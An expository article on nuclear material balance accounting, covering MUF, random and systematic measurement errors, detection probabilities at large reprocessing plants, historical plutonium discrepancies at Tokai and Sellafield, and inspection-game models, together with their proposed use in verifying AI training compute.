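# Material balance verification games and their use in accounting for AI compute

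## The material balance, the operator and the inspector

Material balance accounting is a way of checking whether a controlled substance has gone missing from a place that may lawfully hold it. Its best-known use is in nuclear safeguards, the inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons. Mints and alcohol producers have kept such accounts since long before nuclear safeguards existed, and *Material Accountability* (Avenhaus, 1977) applied the same mathematics to rare metals, sulphur passing through oil refineries, and arms control. More recently, AI policy researchers have proposed a similar check for computing power, in which an outsider would compare the work a data centre's chips could have done with the work its owner reports.

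In all these cases, an agreement permits an activity but forbids one use of it, and the party that runs the activity also keeps the books. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, a state without nuclear weapons may run a plant that processes plutonium, but it may not take plutonium out of the plant for a bomb. The *operator* runs the plant, keeps its records and could falsify them. The *inspector* comes from outside, checks the records and decides whether to raise an alarm. Avenhaus thought that states accepted this kind of international inspection partly because a material balance is based on numbers, whereas surveillance depends more on the impressions of individual inspectors.

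### The balance over one period

The inspector first needs a boundary around the *balance area*, which may be a whole plant or part of one, and the dates of two successive stocktakings. The time between the stocktakings is the *balance period*. The IAEA requires that the operator be able to determine the quantity of material in every transfer across the boundary and, when necessary, the stock inside it.

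At the first stocktaking the operator measures the opening stock, I₀. Over the period the operator records what comes in and what goes out, and receipts minus shipments give the net flow, F. (The literature usually writes D for the net flow. The letter F keeps it apart from the D statistic, which compares the operator's figures with the inspector's own measurements.) Opening stock plus net flow is the *book inventory*, the amount that ought to be in the area at the end. The second stocktaking then gives the *measured inventory*, I₁. The difference between the two is the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

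MUF = I₀ + F − I₁

MUF is positive when material appears to have been lost and negative when it appears to have been gained. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, part of the documentation for a nuclear accountancy software package, defines MUF equivalently, as inputs minus outputs minus the change in stock.

Avenhaus uses a sketch by the Bavarian comedian Karl Valentin to explain the difference between book inventory and measured inventory. A delivery man brings a landlady a birdcage with no canary in it. He argues that the canary must be inside because he put it there himself, shut the door and watched the cage all the way. She keeps replying that there is no canary. The book inventory corresponds to what the delivery man infers should be in the cage, and the measured inventory to what the landlady finds there.

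Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 385 kg. The net flow is 15 kg and the book inventory 135 kg. At the closing stocktaking the operator finds 133.2 kg, so

MUF = 120 + 15 − 133.2 = 1.8 kg.

Material unaccounted for (MUF) can differ from zero even if nobody took anything. Matter does not vanish, so the true quantities must balance, but the operator has only measurements of them, and each measurement is a little off. Some material may also leave the area unmeasured. How much this matters depends on the form of the material. In a store of sealed fuel assemblies, the operator can simply count, and the IAEA treats any nonzero MUF as a problem to investigate. In a plant that handles powders, liquids or gases, the IAEA expects a nonzero MUF even when everyone is honest. Avenhaus found the name misleading because in most cases the operator has accounted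 for the material, though with measurement errors. He would have preferred "book-physical inventory difference", but by 1977 agreements and treaties already used MUF.

### The test for a loss

Whether 1.8 kg is a lot depends on how large the errors usually are. The standard deviation of MUF, written σ, expresses this. If the errors in the three terms are independent, their variances add up:

σ² = var(I₀) + var(F) + var(I₁)

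Suppose the standard deviations in the example are 2 kg for each stocktaking and 1 kg for the net flow. Then σ² = 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, so σ is 3 kg, and an apparent loss of 1.8 kg is well within the range expected from measurement error. In real plants, σ depends heavily on how much material passes through.

Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, state the test in its standard form. They assume that MUF follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. If no material has gone missing, the curve is centred at zero. If an amount μ has gone missing, the curve is centred at μ and has the same width. To decide which curve a single observed MUF came from, the inspector fixes a threshold s in advance and raises an alarm if MUF exceeds it.

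The inspector can go wrong in two ways. The *false alarm probability*, α, is the chance of an alarm when the operator is honest. The *non-detection probability*, β, is the chance of no alarm when the material really has gone, which makes 1 − β the detection probability. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution (the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point),

α = 1 − Φ(s/σ)  and  1 − β = Φ((μ − s)/σ).

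For the plant with σ = 3 kg, three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold s | False alarm probability α | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg | Chance of detecting a loss of 4 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 kg | 5% | 85% | 38% |
| 7.0 kg | 1% | 63% | 16% |
| 9.0 kg | 0.13% | 37% | 5% |

With σ fixed, lowering the false alarm probability α also lowers the probability of detection. Once α is set, the detection probability depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so the only way to improve both is to measure more precisely. According to Avenhaus, at a false alarm probability of 5%, the inspector has a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 3.3σ, which is 9.9 kg in this plant. The IAEA usually keeps α low, for example at 1%, because someone has to investigate each alarm. It mentions limits of two or three standard deviations as typical.

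A MUF of 1.8 kg sets off no alarm at any of the three thresholds, but this is only weak evidence that the operator is honest. If the operator had removed 2 kg, even the strictest threshold would have triggered an alarm only about one time in six.

### Significant quantities, diversion and falsification

The test needs a value for μ, which has to come from a judgement about how much material would be dangerous rather than from statistics. The IAEA calls this amount the *significant quantity* and defines it as roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The 2022 edition of its glossary gives 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it gives 25 kg of contained uranium-235. Both values allow for losses in conversion and manufacture, so they are not critical masses, the amounts that can sustain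 a chain reaction.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that writers often mistake significant quantities for the least material a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted that figure, so the choice is a matter of budgets as well as physics. The table shows how the choice also affects the probability of detection. With the same plant, the same instruments and a threshold of 4.9 kg, the inspector has an 85% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity by the IAEA's definition, but only a 38% chance by the American one.

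*Diversion* is the removal of material for a purpose that the agreement forbids. Under most states' agreements with the IAEA, it includes removal "for purposes unknown", so the inspector does not have to find a weapon or a plan for one. *Falsification* is when the operator knowingly reports wrong data to hide a diversion.

An operator who takes 8 kg of plutonium from the example plant could report the remaining stock truthfully. The closing figure would then be 125.2 kg instead of 133.2 kg, and MUF would be 9.8 kg, above all three thresholds. This operator is relying on measurement error to hide the loss, and with these particular errors it doesn't. The operator could instead still report 133.2 kg, which would keep MUF at 1.8 kg. Overstating shipments or understating receipts works too. If the false entries match the theft, they move the centre of the curve back to zero, and the chance of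 an alarm at the lowest threshold falls from 85% to 5%, the same as for an honest plant. The balance test alone is then useless for detecting the theft, and the inspector has to measure some of the material independently.

Ordinary statistics is not enough here because an operator can choose whether to divert, how much to take, and how to hide it, anticipating the inspector's likely response. Avenhaus and Zamir therefore model the situation as a game between two players. Both see the resulting MUF, but only the operator knows whether it reflects a diversion. A sensible threshold then depends not only on σ but also on how much a false alarm would harm each side, how much the operator would gain from an undetected diversion, and how much it would lose if the diversion were discovered.

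### Training compute

The proposals for AI need a unit to replace the kilogram. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation on real numbers as computers store them, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it. *Declared training compute* is the total that the operator reports. Data centres can log time most easily, however. A *chip-hour* is one AI chip in use for one hour, and converting chip-hours into FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and its *utilisation*, the share of that peak it reaches in practice. Engineers have two measures of utilisation, which differ in whether they count repeated operations. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation, performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 29 days. If the operator reported the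 same chip-hours but put utilisation at 30%, the declared total would drop to 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run that had reached a limit of 10²⁵ would appear to be 25% below it.

One reason to want such a limit is that the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for the risk that a model poses, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. But a state that holds back alone may fall behind, so states may refuse limits on their own AI development unless they can check that others keep to them, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes a similar approach for regulating AI companies, which would regularly report how they use their compute and have outside auditors check the reports. The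 general name for this is *compute accounting*. Scher and Thiergart write that an operator would have to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. This is close to a balance test in which the unexplained chip-hours correspond to MUF and the forbidden training run to the significant quantity. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a detailed log of chip-hours and think that robust auditing could hold the error to about 6% even against companies that try to cheat. Whether 6% is good enough depends on the limit. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP as about a hundred times below the level of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). For a company that runs 100,000 of the chips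 above all year, 6% of the chip-hours would be enough for seven training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, but for less than a tenth of a single run of 10²⁷.

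## How much can disappear inside measurement error

A percentage error that is harmless at a small site can hide a dangerous amount of material at a large one, because the dangerous amount does not grow with the site. Avenhaus compares two plants that both measure their material to within about one percent. The zinc plant processes several hundred tonnes a year, and its owner pays a noticeable tax on waste only after losing some tens of tonnes. The plutonium plant processes one tonne a year, and a few kilograms are enough for a bomb. The errors hardly matter at the zinc plant, but one percent at the plutonium plant is 10 kg, more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg.

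The key question is therefore how σ, the standard deviation of MUF, grows with the size of the plant. The operator must calculate σ from the errors of every scale, tank and laboratory method that contributes to the balance, and these errors do not all combine in the same way.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a plant receives plutonium in solution, one tankful at a time, and the operator measures each tankful. A *random error* changes from one measurement to the next, so some readings are slightly high and others slightly low. A *systematic error* stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument. If the calibration makes the tank seem 0.1% larger than it is, the operator overstates every tankful by 0.1%.

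Sandia National Laboratories uses a simple model in which the measured value is the true value multiplied by (1 + R + S), where R is the random error and S the systematic one. Write δr and δs for the standard deviations of R and S. If the operator measures a total amount T in n equal batches with the same instrument, the error in the total has two parts:

random part = T × δr / √n

systematic part = T × δs

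Random errors partly cancel because some readings are high and others are low, while systematic errors add up in proportion to throughput. If a plant doubles its output by processing twice as many batches of the same size, the random part of the total error grows by about 41% and the systematic part doubles. The variance of the total error is the sum of the squares of the two parts.

The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the uncertainties that a typical plant laboratory or an inspector should be able to achieve under normal conditions. For the volume of liquid in the best measuring tanks at new, large plants, it gives 0.05% for the random error and 0.1% for the systematic error. If 8,000 kg of plutonium pass through such a tank in a year, in 200 tankfuls of 40 kg, the random error is 8,000 × 0.0005 / √200, or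 about 0.3 kg, and the systematic error is 8 kg. The calibration of a single tank therefore contributes an error of one significant quantity, and measuring the concentration of plutonium in the liquid adds further error. Measuring more often would reduce only the random error.

At a meeting in 2010, some laboratory experts objected to stating the two errors separately, because the standard international guide to measurement uncertainty uses one uncertainty figure for each result. The people who evaluate balances for the IAEA replied that they needed both numbers to work out the error of a sum, and the participants agreed to publish both along with a combined value. For the tank above, the combined value is 0.12%. An analyst with only that number could not tell whether the error over the year was 0.7 kg (if all of it were random) or nearly 10 kg (if all of it were systematic).

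Some systematic errors cancel out. The operator usually measures the opening and closing stocks with the same instruments, and Sandia's formula for σ contains a correction for this. With I₀ and I₁ for the two stocks, the variance of the change in stock works out to

(I₀² + I₁²) × δr² + (I₁ − I₀)² × δs².

The systematic error therefore acts only on the difference between the stocks. A scale that reads 1% high overstates an opening stock of 120 kg by 1.2 kg and a closing stock of 133 kg by 1.33 kg, but it overstates the 13 kg increase by only 0.13 kg.

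The same can happen with flows. *Assessment of Material Unaccounted for (MUF) and Inspection Efforts* (Kraska, Otto and colleagues, 1972) works through the measurement errors of a planned uranium enrichment plant. It assumes that the operator would use the same equipment to weigh and chemically analyse everything that entered or left, so the systematic errors from weighing and chemical analysis would cancel. The plant needed separate mass spectrometers for the different streams to avoid cross-contamination, and the errors of these instruments remained. Waste made up no more than 0.5% of the incoming material, but the operator could measure it only poorly and in few batches, so over a year with one stocktaking its errors alone multiplied σ by 2.3. The stocks hardly mattered, because the variance from an accurate annual stocktaking was about 200 times smaller than the variance from the flows.

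Fewer errors cancel at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and chemically separates out the plutonium. The plutonium enters in a highly radioactive mixture and leaves as a purified product, and the operator measures it in different tanks at the two ends, each of which can introduce its own errors. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a problem with the input tank at the Rokkasho plant in northern Japan, where the operator works out the level from the pressure of air bubbling through tubes. The designers had put sheaths around the tubes to keep them steady, but air collected under the sheaths and made the pressure readings wrong. Engineers noticed this during trials before the plant took in any radioactive material, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great expense. If they had missed it, every measurement of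 incoming plutonium would have been wrong, and repeating the measurements would not have revealed the error.

### A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year

The IAEA's glossary also lists the relative standard deviation that inspectors should expect for the material balance as a whole at each type of plant. It is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing.

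Take a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. That was the upper estimate for Rokkasho in Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk* (2002). At 1% of throughput, σ is 80 kg. The chance of detecting a loss follows from the two formulas for the false alarm and detection probabilities. Let U be the inverse of Φ, so that U(0.95) = 1.645 is the point on the standard bell curve with 95% of the area below it. A false alarm probability of α then requires a threshold of s = σ × U(1 − α), and putting this threshold into the formula for detection gives

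1 − β = Φ(μ/σ − U(1 − α)).

At α = 5%, the threshold is 1.645 × 80, or 132 kg. If the operator removes 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, μ/σ is 0.1 and the detection probability is Φ(0.1 − 1.645) = Φ(−1.545), or about 6%. This is only about one percentage point higher than the chance of an alarm with no theft. A 95% chance of detection again requires a loss of 3.29σ (twice 1.645), which here is 263 kg, or almost 33 significant quantities. With α at 1%, the inspector would detect the 8 kg loss only 1.3% of the time, and the loss needed for 95% detection would rise to 318 kg.

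The same percentage error can hide a larger loss at a plant that handles more plutonium. The German reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe, which ran from 1971 to 1990, produced about 300 kg of plutonium a year. A 1% error there gives a σ of 3 kg, as in the earlier example, and so the same 85% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg. The larger plant can have the same percentage error and be almost unable to detect a loss of that size.

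The 1% is an old number, however. The IAEA derived it in the 1970s from operating experience. Its own report on the target values says that nobody has revised the figure and that it reflects what operators could achieve several decades ago, though inspectors can still use it as an outer limit. A modern plant may do better. For a throughput of 8,000 kg and a false alarm probability of 5%, these are the effects of a more accurate balance:

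| σ as a share of throughput | σ | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 kg | 6% | 263 kg |
| 0.5% | 40 kg | 7% | 132 kg |
| 0.2% | 16 kg | 13% | 53 kg |
| 0.1% | 8 kg | 26% | 26 kg |
| 0.03% | 2.4 kg | 95% | 8 kg |

Halving the error from 1% to 0.5% halves the amount an operator can take with little risk, but it barely changes the chance of detecting 8 kg. To detect 8 kg reliably, the operator and inspector would need a σ of 0.03% for the entire balance. In the best tanks, the target for the systematic error in measuring volume alone is more than three times that.

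Repeating measurements does not reduce systematic errors, so the obvious remedy is to estimate and subtract them. Suzuki and Burr (2009), in *Self-Authentication of Solution Monitoring Data for Large Reprocessing Facilities*, describe a project to do this for individual tanks, using records from the Tokai plant in Japan and the Savannah River Site in the United States. This correction may well reduce σ, but it would have to remove nearly all of the bias to move a plant of this size from the top row of the table to the bottom one.

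### What the missing plutonium turned out to be

The calculations so far assume that an honest plant's MUF averages zero and varies only because of measurement error. Real plants have had MUFs far from zero for years. In January 2003, for example, the Japanese government announced that the Tokai reprocessing plant, which began operating in 1977, had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than it should have, a shortfall of more than 25 significant quantities (*Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, The Japan Times, 2003).

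Strictly speaking, the 206 kg was a *shipper/receiver difference*, the amount that the sender of a batch declares minus the amount that the recipient measures. Nobody can weigh the plutonium inside spent fuel. The power stations had calculated it with computer models of their reactors, and the Tokai plant could measure it only after dissolving the fuel. The total was the sum of these differences up to September 2002. On 1 April 2003 the science ministry published an explanation, MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), which divides the 206 kg as follows:

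| Where the plutonium went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Into liquid waste with the washings from filters, bypassing the tank where the operator measured the input | 106 kg |
| Radioactive decay between the power station and the input measurement | 29 kg |
| Into solid waste, stuck to the metal tubes that had held the fuel | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The operator found most of the 106 kg by improving its analysis of the waste tanks, and some in waste it had already turned into glass. It estimated the 12 kg with a neutron detector it had developed with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The accounts had left out the decay until 1994. The ministry put the remaining 59 kg at about 0.9% of all the plutonium the plant had processed, and considered a difference of that size plausible given the errors in the measurements and in the reactor calculations. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium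 removal figures revised* (2003), the IAEA endorsed the findings. Some of the 59 kg probably comes from the power stations' models, since Ehinger and Johnson report that studies of Tokai's records found a different bias for each type of reactor.

The explanation took years, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* (2003). The IAEA had inspected the plant since 1977 but agreed with Japan on random sampling of the liquid waste only in 1996. In 1998 it told the Japanese authorities that its results differed from the operator's declarations. Further studies followed while the plant was shut down between 1997 and 2000, and the corrected accounts came in 2003. The ministry conceded that the process had been too slow.

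The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium. The accounts alone could not have supported this conclusion, because even after the correction they left 59 kg unaccounted for over 25 years, more than seven significant quantities. The ministry's explanation therefore also cites seals, surveillance and inspections of the plant. Someone who distrusted those measures would have no reason to be reassured by the corrected balance.

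A second discrepancy at Tokai arose in a plant that made plutonium fuel. In May 1994 officials admitted that about 70 kg of plutonium had accumulated as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed chambers in which workers handle dangerous powders. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reports that the operator had expected about 1.5 kg in each box but found 43 kg in three. Officials had known of the problem since 1988 but did not show the discrepancy in the plant's totals until the Nuclear Control Institute, an American advocacy group, asked about it. Japanese officials insisted that the plutonium had never been missing, because they knew where it was and IAEA inspectors had verified it that April. But the method for measuring the dust had an official error of 10%, and some engineers said it could be as high as 15%. For 70 kg, that is an uncertainty of 7 to 10.5 kg, or about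 one significant quantity, even though the plutonium's location was known.

In February 2005 a similar figure came from the British reprocessing site at Sellafield, where the accounts were short by nearly 66 pounds (30 kg) of plutonium. The UK Atomic Energy Authority called the figure "within international standards" and saw no evidence of a real loss, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can't Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*. That may be true, but "within international standards" means only that measurement errors can produce a shortfall of that size, and a theft of 30 kg could have produced the same figure.

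None of these accounts describes a diversion. The Tokai plants lost track of plutonium because it stuck to equipment or took a route that nobody measured, and the smaller Karlsruhe plant had a similar problem. Ehinger and Johnson write that its operator filtered samples before analysing them, and so did not measure the plutonium in undissolved particles of fuel.

Such losses are harder for an inspector to handle than random scatter in the readings, because they push the balance in the same direction every period, as steady theft would. Avenhaus noted that the expected loss at a new plant is greater than zero. An inspector can estimate a plant's normal loss from its history and subtract it, but if the operator has been stealing from the beginning, that estimate will include the stolen material.

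### The dispute over large plants

Suzuki and Burr give the goal of plutonium accounting as detecting the loss of 8 kg within one year. Critics have long argued that the IAEA cannot meet this goal at a large reprocessing plant. Greenpeace wrote in 2002 that the theft of tens of kilograms a year from Rokkasho would go undetected. The formula supports this claim for the balance test, which detects a loss of 50 kg only 15% of the time when σ is 80 kg. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese anti-nuclear group, added in its *Data* that a MUF below one significant quantity each year can add up to more than that over several years. CNIC also expected larger discrepancies at Rokkasho than at Tokai. Tokai separated 259 kg of plutonium in 2004, while the tests planned for Rokkasho were by themselves to separate about 3.5 tonnes.

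Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, maintains that the IAEA's system still rests on its ability to show that nothing has gone missing from declared plants. One could object that a state that wanted a bomb would build a secret plant instead of stealing from an inspected one, and Lyman acknowledges that the crises over Iraq, North Korea and Iran had drawn attention to secret plants.

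Defenders of the system mostly accept the arithmetic but reply that the inspector does not rely on the annual balance alone. Between 1988 and 1992, more than 50 experts from five countries, the European Commission and the IAEA met to work out how to inspect a plant the size of Rokkasho. Ehinger and Johnson recount that the group recommended seals and cameras wherever possible, with two independent systems for material that would be hard to measure again. It also recommended automatic monitoring of the process, an on-site IAEA laboratory, and much more frequent balances.

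The monitoring tracks the liquid in the tanks continuously. At Rokkasho, according to Suzuki and Burr, the IAEA receives a direct pressure signal from 12 tanks and a copy of the operator's electronic signal from another 80. If the level in a tank drops when no transfer is due, the inspector can see it within the day instead of looking for a few missing kilograms in a total of 8,000. Each tank is in effect a very small balance area, so its σ is also small.

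Suzuki and Burr tested the idea on a simulated row of four tanks containing plutonium, uranium and nitric acid. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and compared the simulated measurements with a model's predictions. When a thief removed solution from the second tank without replacing it, the volumes in the second and third tanks were abnormally low. When the thief replaced the solution with nitric acid, the plutonium and uranium concentrations and the density fell instead. Measurements from the fourth tank did not reveal the theft without replacement, so the inspector needs trustworthy data from tanks near the loss.

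The method is much weaker against slow losses. In a second simulation, covering 30 batches over a year, the volume in one tank fell slightly short in each batch. This made the running total of the differences between neighbouring tanks drift, but the tanks' systematic errors also made it drift unpredictably. Suzuki and Burr concluded that such small, long-lasting discrepancies are hard to detect. They summarise earlier studies as finding a high probability of detecting abrupt losses and a moderate probability of detecting protracted ones.

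More frequent balances have a similar limit. Suppose the inspector closes the balance of the 8,000 kg plant every month, and σ is again 1% of throughput, or 6.7 kg for each month. To keep an honest operator's chance of any false alarm at 5% over the whole year, each monthly test must have an α of about 0.4%. This treats the monthly errors as independent and ignores the errors of the extra stocktakings. If the operator takes 40 kg in a single month, that month's test is almost certain to detect it, whereas the annual test would detect it 13% of the time. If the operator takes only 8 kg, the monthly test detects it 8% of the time. An operator who plans ahead can therefore spread the loss over many months.

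Short intervals between balances also reveal a theft sooner. A test that detects a theft after eleven months is of little use if the thief needs only weeks to make a weapon. In the 1980s American laboratories experimented with closing balances every hour. Hourly balances seemed very expensive, while monthly ones needed only a little more instrumentation. This work led to an American rule, cited by Suzuki and Burr, that requires domestic plants to detect the loss of 2 kg of plutonium within seven to ten days.

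Putting such a scheme into daily use took a lot of work at Tokai. Researchers there studied frequent balances from 1978, but the IAEA did not put them into practice until 1991. According to Ehinger and Johnson, a major problem was that the operator lacked reliable figures for its own measurement errors, which are needed to calculate σ. Some of the plutonium was always in pipes, pumps and evaporators, where inspectors could only estimate it. The stock also kept moving, so the operator had to declare all of it at a single cut-off time and the inspector had to verify it soon afterwards. Much of this difficulty came from fitting safeguards into a finished plant. At Rokkasho, the IAEA began planning in 1987, years before operation, and took part in calibrating almost 100 tanks. Even so, the operator's contracts made design changes very difficult.

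The critics are right about the balance itself. Nothing in the reply brings the probability of detecting a slow loss of 8 kg anywhere near 95%. The additional measures do make a large, sudden theft very risky, and they force a thief to get past seals, cameras and tank monitors as well as the accounts. Their protection against a slow theft is harder to quantify, because a camera has no measurement error (σ) from which to calculate a detection probability. Suzuki and Burr tried to quantify such measures with simulations, and the results are least favourable where the balance is also weakest.

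The basic approach has not changed since. The IAEA's 2022 report on target values still calls detecting diversion from declared plants the core technical objective of its inspections, and the material balance the keystone of its accounting. It bases the target values on more than 30 years of paired measurements by operators and inspectors. These show how accurate the individual measurements are, but not how often a real theft would be detected. Because experiments alone could hardly supply detection probabilities, Sandia estimates them by simulating a plant's errors many times. Its documentation warns that measurement uncertainty limits every statistical technique for analysing MUF. Japanese reprocessing also supplied no new evidence in 2025, when the country recovered no additional plutonium from spent fuel, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF).

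## Choosing whether to divert and when to raise an alarm

Even a 6% chance of detection may deter an operator who has little to gain from diversion and a great deal to lose. Because deterrence depends on what the operator could gain and lose, the analysis has to model the operator's decision as well as the measurements.

In an ordinary statistical test, the statistician compares a null hypothesis (nothing is missing) with an alternative hypothesis (an amount μ is missing), and the truth does not depend on the test. A machine that underfills bottles, for example, does so regardless of how strictly they are checked. An operator, however, decides whether the alternative hypothesis is true and can do so with the inspector's test in mind, so it might wait until checks are lax. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) therefore treats inspection as an extension of hypothesis testing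 in which the inspected party can manipulate the data. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) excludes quality control because it has no adversary. It also excludes the wartime hunt for a submarine, because the crew acts strategically but breaks no rule by hiding.

### The moves and the payoffs

Avenhaus and Zamir begin with a *static game*, in which it matters whether the inspector detects a diversion but not how soon. The operator first either behaves legally or diverts the amount μ. Both sides then see the MUF, which includes measurement errors, and the inspector must decide from this figure alone whether to raise an alarm. For now the operator keeps honest books, so a diversion shifts MUF by μ.

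The amount μ is fixed. Avenhaus and Zamir assume that a smaller diversion is worthless to the operator and harmless to everyone else, and that a larger one brings no extra benefit. The significant quantity works in roughly this way, though a real operator might well value half the plutonium needed for a bomb.

Each side's payoff depends on what the operator did and whether the inspector raised an alarm:

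| | Operator behaves legally | Operator diverts |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | inspector 0, operator 0 | inspector −1, operator +1 |
| Alarm | inspector −e, operator −h | inspector −a, operator −b |

Payoffs are scaled so that the operator gains 1 and the inspector loses 1 from an undetected diversion. An operator who is caught loses *b*, and an honest operator who suffers a false alarm loses *h*, which is smaller than *b*. The inspector loses *e* from a false alarm and *a* from a justified one, since the safeguards still failed to prevent the diversion. Both *a* and *e* are less than 1 because an undetected diversion is the worst outcome for the inspector. Avenhaus and Zamir usually also take *a* to be larger than *e*.

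Neither side can settle on a single predictable course. If the operator were certain to behave legally, every alarm would be false and the inspector would do best never to raise one, but then the operator could divert safely. If the operator were certain to divert, the inspector would always raise an alarm, and the operator would do better to behave legally and lose only h. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. Here the pair is a test for the inspector and a probability q that the operator diverts.

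Avenhaus and Zamir find it in two steps. They first hold the false alarm probability α fixed and look for the best test, which does not depend on the payoffs. The payoffs then determine α and q.

### The best test for a given false alarm probability

Suppose the inspector may use any test with a false alarm probability of at most α, and the operator has decided to divert. The two sides then care only about the detection probability, 1 − β, which the inspector wants to maximize and the operator wants to minimize. This makes the first step a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss.

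The observation x has probability density f₀(x) if nothing is missing and f₁(x) if μ is missing. The inspector's best test raises an alarm whenever the *likelihood ratio*, f₁(x)/f₀(x), exceeds a constant, which the inspector chooses so that the false alarm probability is α. By the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, no test with the same or a lower false alarm probability is more likely to detect the loss.

The false alarm probability can be at most α. Adding a value of x to those that trigger an alarm raises the false alarm probability by f₀(x) and the detection probability by f₁(x). The inspector therefore maximizes detection by adding the values with the highest ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) first and stopping when the false alarm probability reaches α. Any other selection with the same false alarm probability replaces some of these values with ones that have a lower ratio, so it has a lower detection probability.

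When MUF follows a normal distribution, the likelihood ratio is

f₁(x)/f₀(x) = exp[(μx − μ²/2)/σ²].

If a plant has σ = 4 kg and the diversion is 8 kg, a MUF of 4 kg is equally likely with and without the diversion. A MUF of 8 kg is about 7 times as likely with it, and a MUF of 12 kg about 55 times. Because this likelihood ratio always rises with MUF, the best test is to raise an alarm when MUF exceeds a threshold, as inspectors already do. The threshold for a given α doesn't depend on the size of the loss, μ, so the inspector can set it without guessing μ.

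The operator cannot improve on its side either. A larger diversion would be easier to detect, and a smaller one would be worthless. If the operator can take the same total in different ways, for instance by spreading it over several balance periods, this first step also has to identify the plan that is hardest to detect. With one period there is only one plan, and the non-detection probability that results from the best test is

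β(α) = Φ(U(1 − α) − μ/σ).

This is the earlier detection formula turned round. It falls from 1 to 0 as α rises from 0 to 1.

### How the payoffs determine α and q

An honest operator suffers a false alarm with probability α and so expects a payoff of −hα. An operator who diverts expects β − b(1 − β). If the first were larger, the operator would never divert, and if the second were larger it always would. Neither can happen in equilibrium, so the two must be equal, which gives

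β(α) = b/(1 + b) − αh/(1 + b).

Together with the curve β(α) from the first step, this equation determines α.

The inspector's expected payoff is −q[a + (1 − a)β(α)] − (1 − q)eα. The first part is the loss if the operator diverts, and the second the cost of false alarms if it doesn't. For the inspector to have no reason to change α, this payoff must be at its maximum. Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

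e/q = e − (1 − a)β′(α).

Here β′(α) is the slope of the curve, which is negative. Its absolute value is the number of percentage points of detection probability the inspector gains by accepting one more percentage point of false alarm probability, and it equals the likelihood ratio at the threshold.

Suppose b = 1, h = 0.2, a = 0.5 and e = 0.2. Then an operator that is caught loses as much as it would have gained by escaping detection, and each side loses a fifth of that amount from a false alarm. The first equation becomes β = 0.5 − 0.1α.

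For the plant with σ = 4 kg, μ/σ is 2. A threshold of 8 kg gives α = 2.3% and β = 50%, which almost satisfies the equation. Lowering the threshold to 7.98 kg makes the two sides match. The slope at that threshold is −7.3, so e/q = 0.2 + 0.5 × 7.3 = 3.85 and q is 5%.

For the reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, σ is 80 kg and μ/σ only 0.1. The solution is now α = 51% and β = 45%. The slope is −0.99, so e/q = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.70 and q is 29%. The middle row of this table is for the same large plant with a much better balance, accurate to 0.2% of throughput:

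| σ | μ/σ for a diversion of 8 kg | Alarm if MUF exceeds | False alarm probability α | Detection probability 1 − β | Diversion probability q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 2 | 8.0 kg | 2.3% | 50% | 5% |
| 16 kg | 0.5 | 6.6 kg | 34% | 53% | 27% |
| 80 kg | 0.1 | −2.3 kg | 51% | 55% | 29% |

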